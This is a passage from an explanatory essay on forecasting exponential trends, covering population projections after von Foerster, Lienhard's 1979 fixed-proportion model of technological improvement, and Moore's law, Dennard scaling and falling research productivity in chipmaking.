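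Kremer's mechanism explains why the population kept passing the ceilings that Pearl and others had predicted. Their predictions assumed a fixed stock of resources, but the growing population was itself raising the limit. However, a model of this kind can fit past data very well and still fail to predict a change in the trend. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* tests one in which extra people raise the number the Earth can support, up to some distant limit. Its best fits follow the population closely from 1750 to 2012, but they do not predict the slowdown already visible in the censuses. One of them gives 59 billion people in 2100 and another gives 79 billion.

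### Fewer children

The first assumption of Kremer's simplified model failed because people stopped having more children when they had more food. People kept having ideas, and food production kept up with the population. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

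Population growth slowed because birth rates fell faster than death rates. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The fall in death rates shows that hunger did not cause the slowdown. If food had been limiting the population, as Malthus expected, growth would have slowed mainly because more people died.

Von Foerster's paper calculated that keeping the population constant would require roughly halving the birth rate of the time, to a little over two children per family, and proposed a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat". Fertility has since fallen close to that level, but the population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

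It is unclear how much of this von Foerster expected. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ended with an appeal for people to do so. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls it as tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a model with unchanging rules was hopeless, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

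But the paper was vague about who would control the population. It listed suggestions such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. That month a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read about the paper and wrote to von Foerster. MacEachern found her letter in von Foerster's archive (*Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Women in her country had no real choice, she said, because doctors offered only half-safe methods of birth control. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with all of it.

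Her letter contained no numbers, and she could not have said when growth would slow. But she had recognized that many of the births behind the trend were births that the mothers did not want, which no fit to world totals could reveal. Pearl had also named contraception and later marriage as reasons why the world's population would level off. He was right about the cause, but the maximum population he predicted was far too low.

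### How far will birth rates fall?

Demographers now face the reverse problem of predicting when a decline will end. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself in the long run. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that, by the UN's count, 131 of 237 countries and areas are below that level and contain about 68% of the world's people. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly shrink.

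This projection depends on how quickly birth rates fall, which the UN has a poor record of predicting. Astral Codex Ten describes a graph of the UN's successive projections for countries with declining birth rates. The actual rates kept falling steadily, while each new projection showed them starting to level off almost immediately. Pearl and Reed had similarly expected a rising curve to level off too soon. Von Foerster's formula had the opposite problem, extending a trend for too long.

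Two children per woman keeps a population constant, but nothing obvious holds birth rates at that replacement level, because a couple deciding whether to have another child has no reason to consider it. In an August 2026 paper, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick therefore forecast that the population will peak much earlier, at 9 billion people in 2056. They found that the underlying trend in birth rates was still downward in 219 countries and territories and had clearly stabilised in none, according to the Chinese news report *2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). The decline has also spread to poor countries and less educated people, whose larger families demographers had expected to keep the world average up.

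The UN is still right that the decline in fertility must slow eventually. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports that women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990. If the average kept falling at that pace from about 2.2 today, it would reach zero around 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten, South Korea's fertility rate may already have stopped falling, while those of Chile and Colombia have not.

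Demographers can base forecasts for the next two decades on firmer evidence than an extrapolated curve, because most of the women who will give birth in that time are already alive and can be counted. They do not know how many children those women will want, however, and after about 2050 a growing share of mothers will be women who have not yet been born.

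## Clocks, steam engines and aircraft, improved by a fixed proportion in each generation

Population growth slowed because people came to want fewer children. In 1979 the mechanical engineer John Lienhard proposed that the pace of technology also depends on what people want. His paper, which uses records going back six centuries, is the clearest statement of the fixed-proportion argument for technology.

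### An engineer's working life

Lienhard assumed that engineers keep achieving the percentage improvement their society is used to, and that people will "neither demand nor absorb" more than this in one generation. He counted a generation from an engineer's late twenties to late fifties. If the quality of a device was Q₀ in year t₀ and each 30-year generation multiplies it by n, the exponential formula from the first section becomes

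Q/Q₀ = n^((t − t₀)/30)

The time constant, T = 30/ln n, is the number of years in which quality grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72. Lienhard estimated n from the data rather than assuming it was 2.

He considered only technologies too complex to perfect in a few inventions, and only improvements that people strongly wanted and that were limited only by ingenuity. He worked out nine rates himself, took four from a 1973 paper in *Science* by Starr and Rudman, who had proposed a similar formula, and took one from an article on microelectronics. The table lists all 14 by starting date.

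| Technology | Measure of quality | Years | n | T (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 45.1 |
| Steam power | Work per unit of heat | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 32.6 |
| Human flight | Height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 31.0 |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 48.5 |
| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 32.5 |
| Low temperatures | Inverse temperature | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
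| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 24.2 |
| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 16.1 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Radio | Frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 3.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Height | 1926–57 | 807 | 4.5 |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–60 | 100,000 | 2.6 |
| Computers | Speed of addition | 1945–70 | 10¹² | 1.1 |
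| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–76 | 2 × 10⁹ | 1.4 |

The older technologies roughly doubled in quality each generation, as Lienhard had guessed, but the newer ones improved much faster. His argument requires only that each technology's n stay constant. It does not explain why n should be 1.86 for land speed and 10.1 for air speed.

### How steady was the proportion?

The mechanical clock has the longest record. The first clocks gained or lost about half an hour a day. By 1904, a clock at the US Naval Observatory was off by 0.015 seconds a day, making it about 120,000 times as accurate. Lienhard's exponential fits the clock data with a correlation coefficient of 0.97.

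The same data contain large changes of pace, which weakens the case for a constant proportion. The astronomer Tycho Brahe reported a clock error of about 30 seconds a day around 1580, and a clock of 1758 was wrong by about 0.1 seconds a day. Accuracy grew by a factor of 2.6 every 30 years between those dates. The clock listed for Greenwich Observatory in 1850 was slightly worse than the one of 1758, so the record shows no progress for almost a century. Accuracy then grew by a factor of 3.6 every 30 years until 1904.

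The correlation is still high because the data cover a 120,000-fold improvement, which makes individual errors look small. The 1758 clock was about three times as accurate as Lienhard's line implies, and the 1850 clock was less than a third as accurate. These errors would have mattered to a forecaster. Someone who applied the long-run rate to the best clock of 1758 would have expected accuracy to improve almost eightfold by 1850.

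Ballooning is a more extreme case. The French balloonist Pilâtre de Rozier rose 84 feet in October 1783, and by December balloonists had reached 9,000 feet. According to Lienhard, they could go little higher for the next century and a half, until they had breathing equipment. He nevertheless concluded that an established technology improves at a constant rate. His data support the weaker claim that some technologies have a fairly stable average rate of improvement over several generations.

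### Completed: the steam engine

Lienhard recognised two ways for exponential improvement to end. A technology is "completed" when inventions can no longer keep improving it. It is "replaced" when a new development changes the character of the device, as when clockmakers introduced electrical timekeeping elements.

The steam engine is his example of completion. Its thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into useful work. His line for this efficiency starts at 0.57% in 1742 and rises by a factor of 2.5 every 30 years. The next table compares the line with some of the engines he listed.

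| Year | Lienhard's line | Recorded efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 1819 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| 1843 | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| 1902 | 76% | 26.8% |
| 1912 | 103% | 24.8% |

The line passes 100% in about 1911, when an engine would have had to produce more work than the energy in its fuel. Real engines fell behind the line after about 1850. Lienhard attributed this to the materials available and to the second law of thermodynamics, which sets a ceiling well below 100%. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold can turn at most this share of it into work:

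1 − T_cold/T_hot

A steam engine with steam at 200 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can convert at most 34% of the heat it receives into work. Hotter steam raises this limit, but the boiler must be able to withstand it.

James Watt's contemporaries could not have calculated the maximum performance of a steam engine. They measured an engine's "duty", the foot-pounds of work it did per bushel of coal. Early Newcomen engines managed about 5.6 million, and one of Watt's reached 33 million, but engineers could not have inferred a maximum from these figures. Physicists did not work out how much work a given quantity of heat is equivalent to until the 1840s. On Lienhard's assumptions about English coal, a perfect engine would have had a duty of about 880 million. By the 1840s, the best engines had reached about a seventh of that.

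Forecasters learned where the limit was only shortly before engines began to approach it. In the eighteenth century, examining engines more carefully, the way Klein examined the lichen on St Matthew Island, would not have revealed it, because the physics they needed did not yet exist. After 1850 they could have made a good forecast from a thermometer reading and the strength of boiler iron.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

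How close a technology seems to its limit depends partly on how people measure it. An engine's efficiency cannot exceed 100%, but Lienhard measured a clock's accuracy by the number of days it takes to gain or lose one second, which can grow without limit as the error shrinks.

Refrigeration shows how much the choice of measure matters. The coldest temperature on Lienhard's list fell from 20.3 degrees above absolute zero in 1898 to 4.2 degrees in 1908. Measured in degrees below room temperature, cooling had improved from 278 to 294, a gain of 6%, and could never pass 298. Lienhard instead used the inverse of the absolute temperature, minus its value at room temperature. On that scale the same advance was a fivefold improvement. He chose it partly because he considered inverse temperature more fundamental in thermodynamics and partly because it has no upper limit.

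Counting halvings of the temperature can make sense for a physicist, who may well value each one as much as the last because it brings new physical effects within reach. Someone who only wants to freeze meat gains nothing from further halvings. A forecaster therefore has to ask which measure matches what people want from the technology, as well as which one makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

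Engine efficiency can also be measured on a scale without a ceiling. Ausubel (1996), in *Can Technology Spare the Earth?*, fitted a single logistic curve to three centuries of engines, whose efficiency had risen from 1% to about 50% of the apparent limit. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the efficiency achieved to the efficiency still to be gained grows exponentially. That ratio rose from about 0.01 to 1 in 300 years, or 1.5% a year. At this rate, engines would take another 55 years to reach 70% of the limit, which agrees with Ausubel's forecast of about 50 years for fuel cells to reach that level.

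Lienhard considered the steam engine to have been complete for a century. Ausubel treated steam engines, gas turbines and fuel cells as stages of one technology, which was only halfway to its limit in 1996. Both descriptions are reasonable. Lienhard's is more useful to a manufacturer of steam engines, while Ausubel's is better for predicting how much fuel power stations will burn.

### Faster improvement after the 1830s

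Lienhard's most striking finding was that newer technologies improve faster. Time constants stayed near 40 years for technologies that began before the 1830s and then fell steadily. For a technology that began in year s, after 1832, he fitted

T = 40e^(−(s − 1832)/35.8)

Each technology improves at its own constant rate, but one that starts 25 years later improves twice as fast. Lienhard thought this happened because technology "began to breed more technology". Companies set up research laboratories and trained professional engineers, and people who saw machines improving quickly came to expect even faster improvement from new ones. He cited the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the method of inventing.

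The formula gives a time constant of about eight months for devices invented in 1979, so they should improve by a factor of several million every decade. For devices invented in 2026, it gives about nine weeks.

Later estimates show how far off this was. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee divided US patents granted from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields to estimate how fast each was improving. Direct measurements existed for only about 30 technologies. Among these, performance rose fastest where the patents were most central in the citation network, meaning that they lay on many of the paths connecting other patents. The researchers used this relationship to estimate rates for the other fields.

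Each rate is the exponent k in e^(kt), so Lienhard's time constant of eight months corresponds to 150% a year. The average field improved at 19% a year, a time constant of about five years, and more than 60% of fields improved at less than 12.5%. Only 18 of the 1,757 fields exceeded 150%, all related to software. The fastest was computer network management, at 229%. In the version published in 2021, the highest rate was 216%, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

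These very high rates are also the least certain. Researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so there is little to check the rates against. The formula is also sensitive to centrality, which is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86.

Many of the 1,757 fields are old, however, and Lienhard's forecast was about new devices. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) provides a fairer test. It measured the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies. The ten that began between 1979 and 2004 improved by 1% to 60% a year, while Lienhard's formula requires 150% or more. Thermal printing, which began in 1979, improved by 29% a year, with a time constant of about three and a half years instead of the formula's eight months.

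Lienhard was right that later technologies tended to improve faster. Across the 25 technologies, Sood and colleagues found a correlation of over 0.6 between the starting year and the logarithm of the growth rate. But the starting year explains only part of the difference in growth rates. Wireless data transmission and flow batteries, which store energy in liquids, began within two years of each other, yet wireless data transmission improved at 60% a year and flow batteries at 2%. Half of the technologies in Lienhard's table that began after 1880 were electronic or depended on electronics, so he may have mistaken the rapid improvement of electronics for a general feature of the period.

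### What sets the proportion?

Lienhard inferred engineers' habits from how fast their machines improved. He had no direct evidence that engineers aim for the percentage improvement they are used to, and he acknowledged that a historian would want to see their letters and what the public wrote at the time. In *Double in a Lifetime*, a later University of Houston radio talk, he called the inventive mind "animal instinct as much as volition" and said that neither wars nor economics alter the rate of invention.

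His own data on clocks suggest otherwise. Clocks improved unusually fast in the eighteenth century, when governments offered large prizes for a way to find longitude at sea, which requires an accurate clock. Two of the clocks in his data won prizes. Starr and Rudman's explanation fits this better, because they thought the time constant depended on a technology's potential payoff, the priority society gives it and the resources available to develop it.

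Some evidence supports Lienhard. Singh and colleagues found that fields with more patents, a rough sign of more research, did not improve noticeably faster. Pharmaceuticals had 118,000 patents and improved at an estimated 7% a year, while some software fields with a few hundred patents improved at over 150%. But this compares different technologies, and pharmaceuticals may simply be harder to improve. It doesn't show how fast either would improve if its funding doubled or stopped. Integrated circuits, for example, kept improving at the same pace only with a growing number of researchers.

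A 30-year generation also cannot explain the fastest rates in Lienhard's table, because the computer data cover 25 years and the integrated-circuit data 17, both shorter than one working life. The figure of a trillionfold improvement in computers over 30 years is extrapolated from a shorter trend, so no engineer had inherited it as an expectation. Singh and colleagues mention that improvement may instead be exponential because inventors combine existing ideas and have more to combine as ideas accumulate. That process does not require a fixed generation time.

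The choice of examples weakens the argument further, because there are only fourteen and so each decision about what to include matters. Lienhard left out the span of bridges, the height of buildings and the size of ships because he doubted that people were strongly motivated to increase them. He noted that some of these would have supported his argument, so he was not just removing cases that contradicted it. But larger ships often carry cargo more cheaply, which gives shipowners a strong motive to increase their size.

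His conclusion also allows several exceptions. He wrote that technologies improve exponentially while people are motivated to improve them and only ingenuity limits them, until they are replaced or completed. A historian can attribute almost any slowdown to one of these exceptions, but a forecaster needs to know in advance which one will apply and when, and the formula for Q contains no information about that.

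### Replaced: from propellers to jets

The service a technology provides may stop improving once engineers complete the technology, but it often improves faster than before if they replace it. Mechanical clocks reached the end of their trend in the 1920s, but electrical and atomic clocks then made timekeeping far more accurate. A forecaster who correctly predicted that mechanical clocks would stop improving would have been badly wrong to expect the same of timekeeping in general.

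It is difficult to decide what counts as a replacement. Lienhard treated aircraft as a replacement for land transport but drew a single line through airships, propeller planes, jets and rocket planes. But a jet engine surely changes the character of an aeroplane as much as electricity changes that of a clock. The official airspeed record, which excludes rocket planes, shows changes in the growth rate that his single line hides. The last column gives the average yearly growth since the row above.

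| Year | Record (mph) | Aircraft | Engine | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 26 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | – |
| 1912 | 108 | Deperdussin | Propeller | 27% |
| 1923 | 267 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Propeller | 9% |
| 1939 | 469 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 4% |
| 1945 | 606 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 4% |
| 1956 | 1,132 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 6% |
| 1965 | 2,070 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet and ramjet | 7% |
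| 1976 | 2,193 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet and ramjet | 0.5% |

Growth slowed sharply during the propeller era. Propellers work badly near the speed of sound, and by 2017 the fastest piston-engined plane in level flight had reached only 532 mph, 13% more than in 1939. Jets brought faster growth. At top speed, the engines of the last two aircraft worked partly as ramjets, which use the aircraft's speed instead of a compressor to squeeze the incoming air.

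Astral Codex Ten describes the record of aircraft speeds as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was replaced by the next. Each generation follows an S-curve, and together the curves look like one long rise. A forecaster in 1939 could have correctly identified the limit of the propeller and still have been wrong about aircraft speed by a factor of more than four within 40 years.

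The airspeed record stopped rising after 1976, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to a lack of economic and regulatory will to go beyond the ramjet. The SR-71's record from that year still stands, but faster aircraft have flown. The X-15 rocket plane carried a pilot at 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004.

Lienhard anticipated this in 1979, when he wrote that there was probably little motivation left to increase air speeds, because starting, stopping and turning now determined how fast a person could get from place to place. Suppose a journey of 3,000 miles includes three hours on the ground. At 600 mph it takes 8 hours. Doubling the speed saves two and a half hours, but doubling it again saves only an hour and a quarter. Faster aircraft cost more to build, but each doubling of speed saves passengers less time.

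He made a better forecast by thinking about passengers than his formula would have given. If the 1965 record had continued to grow by a factor of 10.1 every 30 years, aircraft would now fly at about 228,000 mph, nine times the speed needed to escape from the Earth.

His prediction for land speed was less accurate. He thought the trend might continue, perhaps with capsules travelling through vacuum tubes, and in the radio talk he said racing cars were still following it. His last figure was 614 mph in 1965. If the trend had continued, the record would have reached almost 1,200 mph by 1997. The record set that year was 763 mph, which still stands.

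### Steps instead of curves

Many technologies improve less regularly than a series of S-curves. Sood and colleagues compared smooth curves with a model in which performance stays flat, jumps, and then stays flat again. The model estimates the typical size of the jumps and the time between them, using data from both the technology in question and others. The researchers withheld the last five years of data for each technology and tried to predict them.

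When the models used only past performance, the median error was 0.45 for exponential growth, 0.27 for a logistic curve and 0.20 for steps and waits. Assuming that performance would not change gave an error of 0.24, lower than either smooth curve. Adding information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors reduced the error of the step model to 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the exponential and 0.31 for the logistic.

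The no-change forecast succeeded partly because the test covered only five years. The average wait between improvements was about a year for magnetic storage but almost 20 years for incandescent lamps, so in many cases the whole test fell between one improvement and the next. Over several decades, a forecast of no change would have failed for almost all of these technologies.

Singh and colleagues argue that, over the long run, a technology's performance fluctuates randomly around an exponential trend. They say that short stretches of its history may look like S-curves, but that the levelling off seldom lasts. For example, they cite a study of the optical equipment used to print computer chips, in which an apparent plateau turned out to be temporary.

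The two findings are compatible. Jumps of irregular size after irregular waits can add up to steady exponential growth over 50 years if the average jump and the average wait stay the same. But this irregularity makes the end of growth hard to recognise, because a permanent halt looks at first like another wait between jumps.

Replacement can be just as hard to recognise. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in screen resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. Sony, which had kept investing in tubes, eventually had to form a joint venture with Samsung to make liquid-crystal screens.

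Sood and Tellis describe a reversal in lighting that took much longer. Gas-discharge lamps, which produce light by passing a current through a gas, stopped improving and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years they improved substantially and took the lead again. For most of that time, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that they had finished improving and been replaced.

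## Transistors and the growing number of researchers behind them

Integrated circuits were the second-fastest-improving technology in Lienhard's table, and they kept improving for decades after he compiled it. They are one of the few technologies for which economists have measured both progress and research effort. Each generation of chips improved on the last by about the same proportion, as the fixed-proportion argument requires, but took more researchers to develop.

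### Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It is named after the American chemist Gordon Moore, who wrote *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Electronics, 1965) and later co-founded Intel.

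Moore's forecast was originally about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip. At any time, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore wrote that it had roughly doubled every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by 90% by 1970.

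Moore based his forecast on only a few data points, the earliest from 1959. He predicted ten doublings in ten years, and in a 2005 interview reprinted with the Electronics article, he recalled that the industry managed nine.

He had already changed the rate by then. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the lines on a chip had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Lines a fifth as wide allow 25 times as many components in the same area, which is fewer than five doublings in 14 years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the rest of the progress came from larger chips and from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had been removing wasted space, and by 1975 little was left. Moore remembered that this work had supplied about half of the progress. He therefore forecast a doubling every two years.

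Moore forecast the new rate well because he divided past progress into its sources and asked which of them would last, but he was wrong about when the new rate would begin. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes him as expecting the change "by the end of the decade". A new kind of memory chip in the laboratory had persuaded him that yearly doubling would last about five more years. That memory turned out to be prone to errors, and the slowdown began at once.

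From then on, the growth came mainly from making transistors smaller. If a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 times its previous value, each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the area, so about twice as many fit. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) told chip engineers that each such step had historically taken three years but that recent ones had taken two, although he had expected progress to slow.

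The same talk included a candid list of limits he had wrongly expected.

| Quantity | Limit Moore had expected | Level in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of printed lines | 1 micrometre, later 0.25 | 0.09 micrometres |
| Thickness of an insulating layer | 100 nanometres | A few nanometres |
| Price of a machine for printing chips | $1 million | Over $10 million |

Moore still thought growth would end. "No exponential is forever," he told the engineers, according to eWeek. "Your job is to delay forever." He described three ways to do so, all already prototyped: better insulating materials, transistors whose controlling electrode wraps around the silicon, and printing with extreme ultraviolet light. Manufacturers began mass-producing them in about 2007, 2012 and 2019, respectively. Moore could see this far ahead because the next few generations of a technology usually exist in laboratories first.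 He said in 2005 that he had never been able to see more than three generations ahead, or about six to eight years.

### Why chips stopped getting faster

More transistors produce more heat, and a chip that cannot shed it fails. For about thirty years, engineers solved this problem by shrinking the transistors. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out rules for making transistors smaller without making chips hotter. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without these rules.

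The power that a switching transistor uses is

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage, and f is how many times it switches per second. Suppose engineers reduce all lengths and the voltage to 0.7 times their previous values. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while the shorter distances allow f to rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Power per transistor therefore falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49, exactly as much as the area does. The chip has twice as many transistors, each of them 1.43 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before.

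Everything depends on the voltage. The next table compares one 0.7 shrink with and without a lower voltage.

| | Lower voltage, faster switching | Same voltage, faster switching | Same voltage, same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Engineers had lowered the voltage from 12 volts to 5 and then further. In 2003 Moore suspected that the limit was around one volt, and he was roughly right, though he added that he had been wrong about many other limits. A transistor never switches off completely, and its leakage current grows exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which it turns on. At room temperature, each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. Moore showed the engineers a chart on which leakage was already rising steeply.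 The chip company Rambus reports a consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007.

The break is clearest in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Personal computers went from about 5 million steps per second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. If growth had continued at that rate, they would now take about 7 trillion, but even the fastest take only about 6 billion. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, so someone who watched only Moore's law would have missed the slowdown. The failure of Dennard scaling ended one of the two exponential trends that had made computers better for their users.

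Designers then spent the extra transistors on more processors, or cores, per chip. Two cores do twice the work of one only if the work can be divided between them. If a share p of a program has to run one step at a time, n cores speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

If 10% of a program's work cannot be split among cores, 16 cores make the program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, matters less for work that repeats the same operation on many numbers, such as drawing images or training neural networks. Graphics processors and AI chips specialise in such work, using thousands of simple arithmetic units and spending less of their power on coordinating them. But some of the gain from specialisation comes only once. After a chip fits its task well, further progress again depends more on better transistors.

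### Density, cost and factories in 2026

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on which version one uses. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling every two years would have brought that number to 218 billion by 2024, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip of that year had 208 billion. Measured by transistors per chip, the law held almost perfectly for 53 years.

However, Intel's chip covered 12 square millimetres, while Nvidia's covers about 1,600, on two pieces of silicon joined together. About 7 of the 26 doublings came from using more silicon. Density doubled only every 2.7 years on average, and it now grows much more slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025, though the name doesn't refer to a measured length. The company advertises about 15% more transistors in the same area than the previous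 generation. Shrinking all lengths to 0.7 times their previous size would give about 100% more.

Fitting 15% more transistors on a piece of silicon makes each one cheaper only if the silicon costs less than 15% more to produce. By many industry estimates, the cost of a transistor has hardly fallen since the early 2010s. If those estimates are right, Moore's law in its 1965 form, which concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least, ended more than ten years ago.

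Chip factories have become more expensive too, though less quickly than some people expected. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2004 remark by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a factory was doubling every three years. An advanced factory cost roughly $3 billion then, and at that rate would cost almost $500 billion now. The actual cost is about $20–30 billion, a doubling about every seven years. Even so, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still make the most advanced processors. One of the newest machines for printing circuits onto chips costs over $350 million.

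Moore correctly predicted in 2003 that the technology would not hit a wall but would "degrade rather gracefully". *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore* reports that in 2005 he gave it another 10 to 20 years before transistors approached the size of atoms. Growth in density slowed well before the end of that period, but it has not stopped.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law was famous for its steadiness, but the effort behind it was anything but steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, measured how much research each doubling took. The four economists defined

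research productivity = proportional growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. If a company spends twice as much only because salaries have doubled, its effective number of researchers stays the same.

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers would produce exponential growth at a constant rate. This is the fixed-proportion argument with the number of researchers stated explicitly. Many economic models of growth, including Romer's, assume constant research productivity.

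Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment. From 1971 to 2014, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors would have been doubling every 41 days by 2014.

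The estimated increase in research ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on which spending counts as chip research. Intel's own research grew by a factor of 347, but this is a poor measure of research in general because Intel was a new company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The most serious possible error is missing early research by companies that later disappeared, which would exaggerate the increase. The economists tried to include such companies. They also assumed that transistor counts had kept growing at a constant rate. If that growth slowed, research productivity fell by more than they estimated.

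Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, where research productivity fell by about 5% a year. They also found it in the American economy as a whole, where research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

The chip industry could probably afford so many researchers because its revenue grew even as transistor prices fell. According to Moore's figures from 2003, the average price of a transistor had fallen over 35 years from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar, but customers bought 300 million times as many, so revenue rose 80-fold. Each improvement made chips cheaper, people found far more uses for cheaper chips, and the extra sales paid for more research on the next improvement.

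Expectations also mattered, much as Lienhard thought. In the 2005 interview Moore called his law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it moved more slowly. This explains why companies aimed for the same proportional gain each time, but they needed growing revenue to keep achieving it.

An industry's revenue cannot outgrow the economy forever. Moore once projected the chip industry's revenue and world GDP on the same chart, and the lines crossed in 2017. He did not expect the industry to take over the entire economy, so he concluded that its growth had to slow. Actual chip sales in 2017 were about half a percent of world GDP.

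### Is constant effort a sensible baseline?

Scott Alexander accepted these findings but did not find them surprising. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Is Science Slowing Down?*, he argued that people should have expected exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. Someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have been earning $50 million by 2018. Life expectancy would have risen so fast that nobody would have died of old age since the 1950s.

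The economists' measure divides the percentage growth in transistors by the number of researchers. At a conference that Alexander attended, many people asked Michael Webb, one of the economists, why they didn't compare the number of transistors directly with the number of researchers, since both grew exponentially. Webb replied that a discovery naturally works as a percentage. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller does so whether a chip has a hundred of them or a million. Later discoveries should then help as much as earlier ones, so if progress needs more researchers, discoveries must have become harder to make.

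Alexander considered three possible reasons for this: only a few brilliant people may make progress, so a growing field mostly adds mediocre ones; universities may have become worse at supporting research; or people may make the easy discoveries first. He preferred the last because the pattern appears in so many fields and centuries. An alchemist discovered phosphorus in the seventeenth century by studying urine, but discovering element 117 took an international team with a reactor and several particle accelerators.

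Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, compares technological progress to the growth of a start-up company. The company's revenue may grow exponentially for years, but nobody expects this to happen without hiring, or worries that revenue growth per employee is falling. He argues that an economy that keeps reinvesting a constant share of its output can pay for exponentially growing research, which can make up for falling research productivity.

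Alexander and Crawford are persuasive about what common sense should expect, but they have not successfully defended the fixed-proportion argument, because their baseline already includes exponentially growing research effort. Crawford himself says that an exponentially growing number of researchers eventually requires an exponentially growing population. Both sides therefore agree that steady growth depends on an input that also has to grow, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

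### What a fixed number of researchers could achieve

An equation from Jones's work makes this dependence exact. Let A be the level of a technology and L the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent a measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. In the first section's notation, φ = 1 − b, so a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth only if b is zero. Suppose instead that b is above zero.

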